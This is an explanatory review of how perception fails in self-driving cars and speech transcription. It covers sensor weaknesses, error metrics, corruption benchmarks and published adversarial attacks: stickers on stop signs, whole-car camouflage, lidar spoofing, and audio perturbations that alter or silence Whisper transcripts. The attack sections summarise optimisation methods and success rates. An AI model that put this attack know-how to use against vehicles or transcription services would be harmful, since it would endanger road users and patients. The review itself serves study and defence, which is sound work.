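# Robustness of AI perception in self-driving cars and speech transcription: how failures are found and reduced

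## How cars and transcription systems perceive, and what counts as a failure

A machine's perception system converts raw sensor signals into statements about the world. In a self-driving car, it uses signals from cameras, laser scanners and radar to identify objects and their positions, such as a pedestrian ahead. In a speech transcription system, it converts sound into words, such as "the patient takes 5 mg". Robustness is the perception system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or designed to cause errors.

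Self-driving cars and speech transcription are both in daily use. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has covered about 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical software now uses speech recognition to write up consultations and sometimes to conduct them.

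### From camera frame to steering command

For about two decades, developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these modules in order. If a camera frame shows a cyclist, for example, a detector, typically a neural network, draws a box around the cyclist and attaches a label and a confidence score. The software then discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is low, the software may accept shadows and posters as real objects, but raising it also makes the software more likely to discard detections of real people.

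A single frame doesn't show how the cyclist is moving, so a tracker links the box to boxes from earlier frames and estimates the cyclist's speed and direction from the sequence. If the detector loses the cyclist briefly, such as for one frame, the tracker can carry the previous estimate forward. The prediction module then forecasts where the cyclist and other road users will be over the next several seconds. The planning module generates a trajectory for the car, such as slowing down and moving slightly left, and the control layer turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Meanwhile, a localisation layer estimates the car's position, often on a detailed map.

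A missing box around a cyclist in one frame is a component-level failure, an error of one model on its own. It becomes a system-level failure if it changes what the whole vehicle does, for instance if the car passes the cyclist too closely. Many component-level failures don't affect the vehicle's behavior, because a later frame or another sensor makes up for them.

Newer end-to-end systems merge the stages, learning to turn sensor data into driving commands as one task. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced the separate stages with a single neural network. Axios reports that Wayve and Waabi follow the same approach. Part of the motive is a mismatch between modules. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers may tune a detector for scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

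"End-to-end" covers a wide range of designs, though. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces an explicit list of objects. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) interprets rare scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens the vision-language part to what Tesla and Wayve describe. The list of objects helps investigators study failures because they can look up whether the car had detected a cyclist, for example. If a network maps pixels straight to steering, there may be no such record, which makes it much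 harder to tell a perception error from a bad decision.

### What each sensor measures, and what defeats it

A camera records brightness and colour, which makes it the sensor that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but it gives distance only indirectly, through geometry. Darkness and fog reduce contrast. A low sun shining straight into the lens over-exposes the image, and *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, lists misread lane markings as one result. Raindrops, grime and ice on the lens are a more ordinary problem, so Waymo fits its cameras with cleaning systems (Waymo, 2026).

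Lidar supplies its own light, so it works by night as well as by day. The common design fires laser pulses and times their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. Thousands of these echoes form a three-dimensional "point cloud". Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, which makes the cloud sparse and unstable, and absorptive surfaces reflect little light.

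Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures range, angle and relative velocity. Lighting has almost no effect on it, and weather has little. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) rates how strongly each condition affects each sensor, on a scale where 3 is moderate, and gives radar 0 for fog and strong light and 2 for snow. Radar's weakness is that it gives only coarse geometry, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also lists interference from other radars and "ghost" objects, which can appear where there is nothing when radio waves bounce off a wall or a barrier.

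Because these weaknesses differ, many developers use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Tesla relies on cameras alone and claims that enough driving data can make up for the missing sensors at a fraction of the hardware cost. Waymo, which like Tesla has a commercial interest in its own approach, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed.

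### From sound to words

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper, an older model that is still a clear example of a widely used design. Whisper takes in sound in 30-second segments, at 16,000 measurements per second. It first converts each segment into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. The software computes one column of the picture every 10 milliseconds, from a window 25 milliseconds long, and divides the pitch range into 80 bands, so each segment becomes a grid of 3,000 columns by 80 rows.

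An encoder, the first half of the neural network, converts the grid into a sequence of internal representations, *h*. The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the step as a formula:

p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c)

Here p_i is the set of probabilities for the next token y_i. It depends on the tokens already written (y_<i), the encoded audio (h) and a prompt (c), which specifies the task and may include earlier text. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" and trained it on preceding text so that context could help with unclear sound.

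That is an advantage, but it is also why poor audio can yield fluent text. If the decoder has written "take one tablet twice a" and a cough covers the next word, "day" is by far the most likely continuation and is probably right. But if the cough covers the number in "take ... milligrams", the audio no longer distinguishes "five", "fifteen" and "fifty", which all fit the sentence. The decoder will still write one of them, and the result will read as smoothly as a correct transcript. With no usable speech at all, the language side of the formula has even more influence on the output.

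The training data add to the problem. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, and the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) points out that nobody had guaranteed the transcripts were accurate. Many of them named the speaker, so early versions of Whisper produced speaker names that were plausible but almost always wrong, until Radford and colleagues trained the model further on transcripts without names. They also reported hallucinations, which are transcripts with no relation to the audio. Whisper can output a "no speech" marker, but the probability of that marker alone was too unreliable to identify silent segments.

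### Counting errors

An object detector can make two basic kinds of error: missed detections, where a real object gets no box, and false detections, where a box marks no real object. Suppose a set of test images contains 10 pedestrians and the detector draws 9 boxes, 8 on different pedestrians and 1 on a poster. It found 8 of the 10 pedestrians, so its recall is 80%, and 8 of its 9 boxes are correct, so its precision is 89%. Testers also have to decide how much a box must overlap the true outline to count as a hit, and a stricter rule lowers both numbers. Neither number depends on where the missed people were, so missing a pedestrian in the car's lane counts the same as missing one far off on the pavement.

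The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER). It adds the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

An invented example shows what the measure leaves out. A doctor warns a patient against combining two drugs that together raise the risk of bleeding:

| | Text | Errors | WER |
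|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | You should not take ibuprofen with your warfarin | | |
| Transcript A | You should not take ibuprofen with **the** warfarin | 1 substitution in 8 words | 12.5% |
| Transcript B | You should **now** take ibuprofen with your warfarin | 1 substitution in 8 words | 12.5% |

Transcript A is harmless. Transcript B turns the warning into an instruction, by one letter.

Such cases occur in real consultations. In one quoted by Ellis and colleagues, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breath about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "not throat" and then described the lips, but the transcript had "not so". The WER was about 12%, but clinicians rated the clinical impact as significant because the text no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom. Another patient's "been feeling fine" was transcribed as "it's sitting fine", with a WER of 33% and no clinical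 impact.

Two clinicians rated 298 patient utterances that contained transcription differences. The study compared the ratings with WER on 278 of them using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement on which 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match, and found a value of 0.21. This result calls for some caution because both raters were eye specialists and they agreed at first on only 79% of cases. The sample also excluded perfectly transcribed utterances, which would all have paired zero errors with zero harm, so the correlation would probably be higher over a full set of transcripts. WER was still a poor guide to which errors are dangerous, which is what a clinic needs to know.

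WER can also overstate errors, because it counts "sixty-eight million dollars" and "$68 million" as different words unless someone standardises the text first. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text reduced WER by up to half on several datasets. Published rates are therefore comparable only if the testers standardised the text in the same way.

### Four sources of failure

A stop sign can illustrate all four. Someone may put stickers on it that make the detector read it as another sign. Fog or mud may hide it. It may have a design that never appeared in the training data. Or the car may recognise it correctly but still fail to stop.

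The stickers create an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Researchers call it a physical attack if the alteration exists in the world, like a sticker or a sound in a room, and not only in a digital file. Attackers usually use a computer to search for the alteration that most disturbs the model's output.

Corruptions are unintentional disturbances, such as fog and mud for a car or background noise for a transcription system. Safety engineers also distinguish between faults and the limits of working equipment, as Possenti and colleagues explain. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition such as a damaged image sensor. A fault can cause an error, meaning a wrong value, which can lead to a failure, the loss of an intended function. Fog in front of an intact lidar is not a fault in this sense.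 A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because working equipment is not good enough for the situation.

The unfamiliar sign is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, which can cause errors even when the input is clear. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Although both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, Whisper's rate was 17.6% and wav2vec 2.0's was 34.8% on CallHome, a set of telephone conversations.

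If a car perceives its surroundings correctly but responds wrongly, the failure is in prediction, planning or control, and better sensors will not fix it. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes may be clear, and a car that has located every object correctly could still drive past the flames when it should turn round. A similar failure in a clinic is when a doctor or a summarising program misreads an accurate transcript.

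### When perception fails anyway

Resilience is the ability of the whole system to stay safe, or to recover, after perception has failed. Suppose spray from a lorry blinds a car's front camera. The perception system is robust to spray if it still locates the lorry, perhaps by radar. If it loses the lorry, but the car detects that its view is blocked and slows to a safe stop, the vehicle is resilient. A transcription service is more resilient if it keeps the recording and has someone check the doses in the transcript against it.

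In a car, much depends on who is supposed to catch the error. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) specifies that the person is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which do all of the driving without requiring a person to supervise. A person must still take over when a Level 3 system requests it, but Levels 4 and 5 never require this.

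Except at Level 5, an ADS is designed to operate only within its operational design domain (ODD), a specified set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. A robotaxi's ODD might be one city's streets in any weather short of heavy snow. This limit protects passengers only if the system can detect when it has reached the limit, which depends partly on perception.

How much of the driving a system does is a poor guide to whether it counts as driver assistance. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can complete a whole trip without intervention, yet it is driver assistance because the driver remains responsible throughout. Waymo's robotaxis run at Level 4. If Tesla's system misses a cyclist, the driver is supposed to brake, whereas in an empty Waymo the rest of the system has to do so.

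## Laboratory attacks with deliberately crafted images, objects and sounds

Researchers have made adversarial examples from images, solid objects and sounds. How far their results apply outside the laboratory depends on what the attacker knew about the model, which model the researchers tested, and whether the altered input was a digital file, a simulated scene or a physical object.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

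Training a neural network relies on a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "stop sign" and a classifier gives it a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If the probability is 0.10, the loss is 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker adjusts the input to increase it, without changing the weights.

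Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, x the original input, y its correct label and δ the change. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S often lets each pixel change by at most a small fixed amount, so that a person would hardly notice. Without such a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of another sign.

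The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient, ∇L, shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α sets the size of the step. The projection, Π, then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. For example, if a pixel starts at a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the limit is a change of 8 and the step size is 2, then the pixel reaches 128 after four steps if brightening it keeps raising the loss. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer uses the same procedure to lower the loss for that answer.

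The search could get stuck on a weak solution, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, taken from standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. The searches ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. From these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured, without claiming a proof, that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better than PGD.

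Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so PGD is a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker either works only from the model's outputs or designs the attack on a similar model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

### From image files to physical objects

A change that fools a classifier in a digital image often stops working once someone prints and photographs the image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the obstacles to attacking road signs. The distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches. Between 40 feet and 5 feet, for example, a sign's width in the image grows eightfold. Light and weather vary, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a camera may not register very faint changes.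 The attacker can also alter the sign but not the trees or buildings behind it.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with changing views by including them in the optimisation. They call the method expectation over transformation:

maximise E_(t~T) [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

In this formula, x′ is the altered object or image, and y_target is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is one randomly chosen way of viewing the object, such as from the left in dim light. T is the full range of views, and E is the average over T. The last term penalises d, the visible difference from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each step of the search uses a new sample of views, so a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores poorly.

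Athalye and colleagues tested the method as a white-box attack on InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier. In digital tests on 1,000 images, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views on average. With 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface colours and took 100 photographs of each. InceptionV3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

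Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. A change that has to work from many distances and angles is therefore hard to keep invisible, which is why attacks on road signs tend to use disguise.

### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same kind of averaging to a stop sign, using photographs taken from different distances and angles as well as computer-generated variations. They confined the change to black and white stickers that looked like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. The attack was white-box and targeted two research classifiers the team had built. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of American sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs but with American stop signs in place of German stop signs, classified 95.7%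 correctly.

The team first photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. LISA-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases, and GTSRB-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of them. The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded on 84.8% of these frames for LISA-CNN and 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a car would probably combine the results from several frames before acting, so consistency across frames matters.

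Some of the margins were narrow. At 5 feet and an angle of 45°, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The team had also cropped the images by hand to match those used to design the stickers, whereas a car's software has to find the sign itself. With partly random crops, the success rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%, which could be dangerous even if the attacker had not planned that error.

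The cropping was part of a wider dispute about whether the result applied to driving. A classifier chooses a label for an image of a sign, but a detector has to locate the sign within a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the attack did not work on the standard detectors then in use. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign, recounts the exchange. One team argued that physical attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. Others then produced attacks that worked despite such changes, and the sceptics replied that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the best detectors. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method fooled YOLO, a common detector.

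More recent work has tried to make the alterations less conspicuous. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) left the number or symbol on a sign uncovered and put the pattern in a narrow band around the edge, which took up less than 10% of the image on average. In white-box digital attacks on four sign classifiers, the best success rates from 100 rounds of optimisation were between 80.1% and 91.95%, and the lowest in the same runs were between 31% and 52%.

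In the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15°. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier they had designed it for, and the success rate fell as distance increased. The short distances are a serious limitation. A sign that fills the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet looks as large at 1.5 metres as a full-size 76 cm stop sign at about 5.4 metres, and a car at normal city speed needs more room than that to stop. To assess whether drivers would notice the altered edge, the team used mathematical measures of image similarity and left tests with people to future work.

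### Camouflage against several cameras

Many current driving systems combine images from cameras around the car into a single map of the surroundings seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view, and detect objects on that map rather than in each image separately. A pattern that fools one camera from one angle may then have little effect, because other cameras also contribute to the map.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a pattern to cover a whole car. Their method compares the bird's-eye map of a scene with the map of the same scene without the car, and adjusts the pattern to make the two more alike around the car's position, as if the road there were empty.

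The team designed the pattern with full access to a model called BEVFormer-base and tested it first in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured detection by average precision, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections, with 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.618 on the normally painted car and 0.191 on the camouflaged one. The best of five earlier camouflage designs, made for single-camera detectors, lowered the score only to 0.559.

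They then stuck the printed camouflage onto a full-size Audi and recorded the car with a six-camera rig. They collected 150 samples each for the normal paint, the new camouflage and one of the earlier designs. Of the detections that BEVFormer-base made with normal paint, 49.6% disappeared with the new camouflage and 30% with the earlier design.

The 30% figure is surprising because, in simulation, the earlier design lowered the same model's score only from 0.618 to 0.567. The two measures are not directly comparable, but part of the physical effect could come from the car's unusual appearance or from differences between the recordings, rather than from the optimised pattern. A fourth set of recordings, with a random pattern on the car, would have helped to separate these explanations. The new camouflage outperformed the earlier design on all four models in the physical test, so its design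 probably accounts for at least some of the effect.

### Attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect

Car makers do not normally publish the weights of their perception models, so the importance of white-box results depends partly on transfer. Eykholt and colleagues left black-box tests of their stickers as an open question, although they argued that an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering. Ji and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both measured transfer with physical objects:

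| Study | Model used to design the attack | Success on that model | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, printed signs | GTSRB-CNN | 78.3% | MobileNetV3 43.3%, ResNet18 46.7%, ResNet50 51.7% |
| Lyu and colleagues, camouflaged car | BEVFormer-base | 49.6% | BEVFormer-small 47.0%, BEVDet-R50 64.4%, BEVDet-R50-CBGS 42.1% |

The printed signs lost between a third and almost half of their effect when tested on the other classifiers. In digital tests, patterns designed on GTSRB-CNN worked fairly well on the other three classifiers, but patterns designed on those three had limited success against GTSRB-CNN, possibly because its architecture is different.

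The camouflage lost little of its effect on average when tested on other models, and it worked better on BEVDet-R50 than on the model Lyu and colleagues had used to design it. They attribute this to the attack targeting the bird's-eye map, which all of these models use in some form. A simulated comparison supports this explanation. When they optimised the pattern against the final detection scores instead, it had little effect even on BEVFormer-base, with an average precision of 0.564, and it transferred poorly. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore offer limited protection if its general design is well known. However, both studies tested only research models, so they do not show how well the attacks would work on commercial cars.

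### False echoes in lidar

An attacker can mislead a lidar by interfering with its measurements, without calculating any gradient. A lidar works out distance from the echo's travel time, so a false pulse that makes an echo seem to arrive 100 nanoseconds late moves the corresponding point 15 metres further away.

*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) uses this effect to hide real objects. A detector recognises a car or pedestrian from the points inside the space the object occupies. If false echoes move enough of those points behind the object, the detector may no longer find it. This is a black-box attack because the attacker does not need to know how the detector works. Based on earlier research on spoofing hardware, the study assumes a device within the lidar's line of sight that can place up to 200 false points within a horizontal angle of 10°.

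Attackers can also remove objects by placing false echoes very close to the sensor. Lidars discard echoes from below a minimum distance, and *You Can't See Me* (2022) showed that the real echo can disappear along with the false one. In a physical test indoors, the attack removed points from the output of a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar. It worked in all three of the sensor's return modes, including one that records two echoes per pulse and might have been expected to keep the real one.

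The attack on the VLP-16 used pulses synchronised with the sensor's own. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that newer lidars make this more difficult because they vary the timing of their pulses at random and mark them with a "fingerprint" that helps to distinguish real echoes from false ones. These features hinder attacks that insert a chosen pattern of points, such as the shape of a car that is not there. But the survey also describes a newer attack that removes real objects from the lidar's view using rapid laser pulses, without synchronisation. Newer sensors therefore protect better against the insertion of false obstacles than against the removal of real ones. Attackers' equipment has also improved. PLA-LiDAR, a physical attack system described in the survey, can insert thousands of false points, and its developers designed tests of whether it would work against a moving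 vehicle.

### Changing the words in a transcript

The same optimisation works on sound. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser of that period, with full knowledge of the model. Their aim was to make a recording produce any phrase they chose:

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), while keeping δ below a set loudness

Here x is the recording, δ is the added sound and t is the chosen phrase. The loss ℓ is low when the model's output is close to t, and c sets the weight of this loss relative to keeping δ quiet. Each time the search succeeded, Carlini and Wagner lowered the loudness limit and searched again, until they could find no further solution.

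The researchers tried 10 wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings, and the model transcribed the chosen phrase exactly every time. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. They could also make the model transcribe classical music as speech, but this took a louder added sound, 20 decibels below the music. Making the model output nothing was easiest, and a change more than 45 decibels below the original was enough. If a clinic used such a model, an attacker with access to both the audio file and the model's weights could in principle change the dose in a dictated prescription.

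These attacks were digital, however, and a little random noise was enough to defeat the basic version. Carlini and Wagner made versions that survived noise or MP3 compression, but the added sound had to be about 10 or 15 decibels louder. None of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, so the researchers judged the real-world threat to be limited.

Other attacks did work when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Carlini and Wagner cite "hidden voice commands", which people find hard to understand as speech, and DolphinAttack, which uses commands that people cannot hear. Both attacks create new sounds that give a device a command, so they cannot make a system transcribe an existing recording as a different sentence.

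In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the added sound beneath louder parts of the recording, where human hearing is less sensitive. A study with listeners confirmed that the added sound was effectively imperceptible, and the attack still produced the chosen full sentence every time. The researchers also made changes that survived the distortions of playback in a computer-simulated room, but they did not test the attack with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

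Attackers with less knowledge of the model have had weaker results. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without knowing its design or weights, and made it output the label they chose in 87% of cases. The added noise did not change what 89% of listeners heard. But a classifier only chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it is easier to attack than a system that produces a full transcript. Another study with the same main title as Carlini and Wagner's, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), laid a "vocal mask" over speech and tested five speech-to-text systems. The systems' average word error rate was 64%, against 28% for people who transcribed the same audio. The masked speech was clearly harder for people too, so some of the systems' errors would probably have occurred with any interference that strong.

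### A sound that silences Whisper

Most of these audio attacks require a new calculation for every recording, which rules them out for live speech. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a single sound that would work on any recording. Whisper, which writes one token at a time, stops when it produces a special marker for the end of the text. If that marker comes first, the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues therefore searched for a short sound, a, that makes this as likely as possible across a whole set of recordings x_j:

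maximise the product over j of P(first token = end marker | a followed by x_j)

The resulting sound lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than normal speech and probably resembles static to a listener. The attack was white-box and digital. The team calculated a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and added it to the beginning of audio files. On recordings not used in the calculation, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty, depending on the model. The transcripts that were not empty came mostly from long recordings, and they were still missing many words. A random sound of the same length had no effect, which shows that the specific pattern caused the result rather than the interruption.

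The sounds worked almost as well on other kinds of speech. Raina and colleagues had calculated them on audiobooks, but the success rates were all above 92% on TED talks, television broadcasts and short volunteer recordings. When the smallest multilingual model translated French, German, Russian and Korean into English, the sound suppressed at least 94% of translations from each language. With the medium-sized model, it suppressed only 10.5% of translations from French and 50.7% from German, with the other two languages in between.

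The sounds also transferred poorly between models, unlike the camouflage on Lyu and colleagues' car. Raina and colleagues found that a sound calculated for one Whisper model was unlikely to silence a model that wasn't used to calculate it, although they could make one that worked on several known models. But many transcription services may use the same publicly available Whisper weights, and an attacker who targets one of those services doesn't need transfer.

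The team tested eight models with 39 million to 769 million parameters, but not the largest version of Whisper, which has 1.55 billion. When they made the sound shorter or quieter, it lost the most effectiveness against the larger and multilingual models, perhaps because those had learned from more data. The near-perfect success rates therefore may not hold for larger or newer speech models.

The harm from an empty transcript depends on how the transcript is used. A doctor would probably notice that the notes of a consultation were blank, but an automatic system that searches transcripts for hate speech might let the recording through. This was the misuse that most concerned Raina and colleagues. They also suggested that the same sound could protect private conversations from automatic transcription.

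### From success rates to risk

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, including in models that do well on ordinary tests. GTSRB-CNN recognised 99.4% of the 181 ordinary stop-sign photographs that Eykholt and colleagues took, and nothing in that score would have warned a developer about the stickers. But a success rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of cars would run the stop sign, or that such events are likely. The chance that an attack harms someone on a given journey is roughly the product of four probabilities:

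P(harm) = P(attack) × P(model errs | attack) × P(vehicle fails | model errs) × P(harm | vehicle fails)

The risk from a crafted attack depends on the chance that someone attempts it, the chance that it fools the perception system, and the chance that the resulting error causes harm. Laboratory studies estimate only the second, under conditions the researchers chose. The third depends on the rest of the vehicle, such as whether its map already shows the stop sign that the camera misreads. The same laboratory result is therefore compatible with a negligible risk or a serious one. For transcription, the equivalent calculation would include the chance that someone notices the error before acting on the text.

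Failed attacks are weaker evidence about a model's robustness than successful ones. As Mądry and colleagues note, nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the worst possible input, so a model that resists every attack tried so far may still be vulnerable to a better one.

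## Benchmark tests under bad weather, noise and unfamiliar conditions

Researchers mostly study the effects of fog, glare and background noise with corruption benchmarks, which apply a fixed list of artificial disturbances to ordinary test data. Other benchmarks consist of scenes that are rare on the road.

### How a corruption benchmark works

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) altered recordings from public driving datasets, including KITTI and nuScenes, in which people had marked the positions of cars, pedestrians and other objects. Their software disturbs the recordings in 27 ways, such as adding fog, blurring images, deleting lidar points or misaligning the lidar and cameras. Each disturbance has five levels of severity, which makes 135 versions. The team applied all 27 disturbances to nuScenes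 and 24 to KITTI, and named the results nuScenes-C and KITTI-C.

They measured detection by average precision (AP), here on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated the relative corruption error (RCE), the share of its clean score that a model loses:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_corrupted) / AP_clean

BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, fell from 41.65 on clean nuScenes data to 5.73 in simulated snow, a loss of 86%. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, fell from 68.45 to 62.84, a loss of 8%.

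A detector's score can drop very little in bad weather and still be low. PointPillars, a lidar detector designed for speed, lost less than 1% in the same snow but scored only 27.57, less than half of BEVFusion's score.

Some of the simulations follow the physics of the sensor. For lidar in fog, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, weakened each recorded echo according to its distance:

I_fog = I · e^(−2αd)

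Here I is the echo's original strength, d is the distance and α is the density of the fog. The 2 is there because the light passes through the fog twice. If α is 0.03 per metre, an echo from 30 metres keeps 17% of its strength, and one from 60 metres keeps 3%. The software also estimates the reflection from the fog itself. If this reflection is stronger than the weakened echo, the software moves the point as if the laser had hit the fog. Other disturbances are simpler, such as dirt on the sensor, which the software imitates by deleting all the points from some of the laser beams.

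### Cameras, lidar and fused systems

The scores that Dong and colleagues published for nuScenes-C give these losses for three detectors:

| Disturbance | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Rain | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Fog | 21% | 26% | 21% |
| Strong sunlight | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| Random noise in the images | 64% | – | 6% |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | – | 65% | 60% |
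| Errors in correcting the lidar for the car's motion | – | 81% | 60% |

Snow and image noise lowered the camera-only detector's score the most. The lidar detector performed well in snow and rain, but it lost most of its score when the software that corrects its points for the car's movement during a scan made small errors.

Dong and colleagues conclude that reliable 3D detection needs lidar or much more robust camera models. The table supports this, but the snow comparison is uncertain. The team simulated snow with a physical model for lidar and with image effects for cameras, and the two may not represent the same snowfall. The sunlight result is also doubtful. A low sun can over-expose a real camera image, yet BEVFormer lost nothing, so the simulated sun was probably too mild, although another camera-only detector, FCOS3D, lost 28%.

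Sensor fusion helped most when a disturbance affected only one sensor, but even then the benefit depended on which sensor the detector relied on. Noisy images barely lowered BEVFusion's score, but losing part of the lidar's view cut it by 60%, even though its six cameras still worked.

Fusion did worse on KITTI-C. In simulated fog, both fused detectors scored about 44, below all six lidar-only detectors, the best of which scored 79. On clean data, one of the fused detectors had the highest score. Dong and colleagues explain that when weather disturbs both sensors, errors from both enter the fused estimate. They attribute the better results on nuScenes-C to bad weather in the nuScenes training data. A second sensor may therefore add little in fog if the model has not learned how fog affects that sensor's data.

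### Rankings that change with the data

Detectors that are more accurate in clean conditions generally also score higher under disturbance. Dong and colleagues found this, as did *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tested 33 models with eight disturbances and extends an earlier benchmark, *RoboBEV* (2023). Kong and colleagues tested 34 lidar models and measured the share of accuracy each one kept, which stayed flat or even fell as clean accuracy rose. Both findings can be true, because a model that drops from 80 to 60 still beats one that drops from 60 to 50, even though it keeps 75% of its score and the other keeps 83%.

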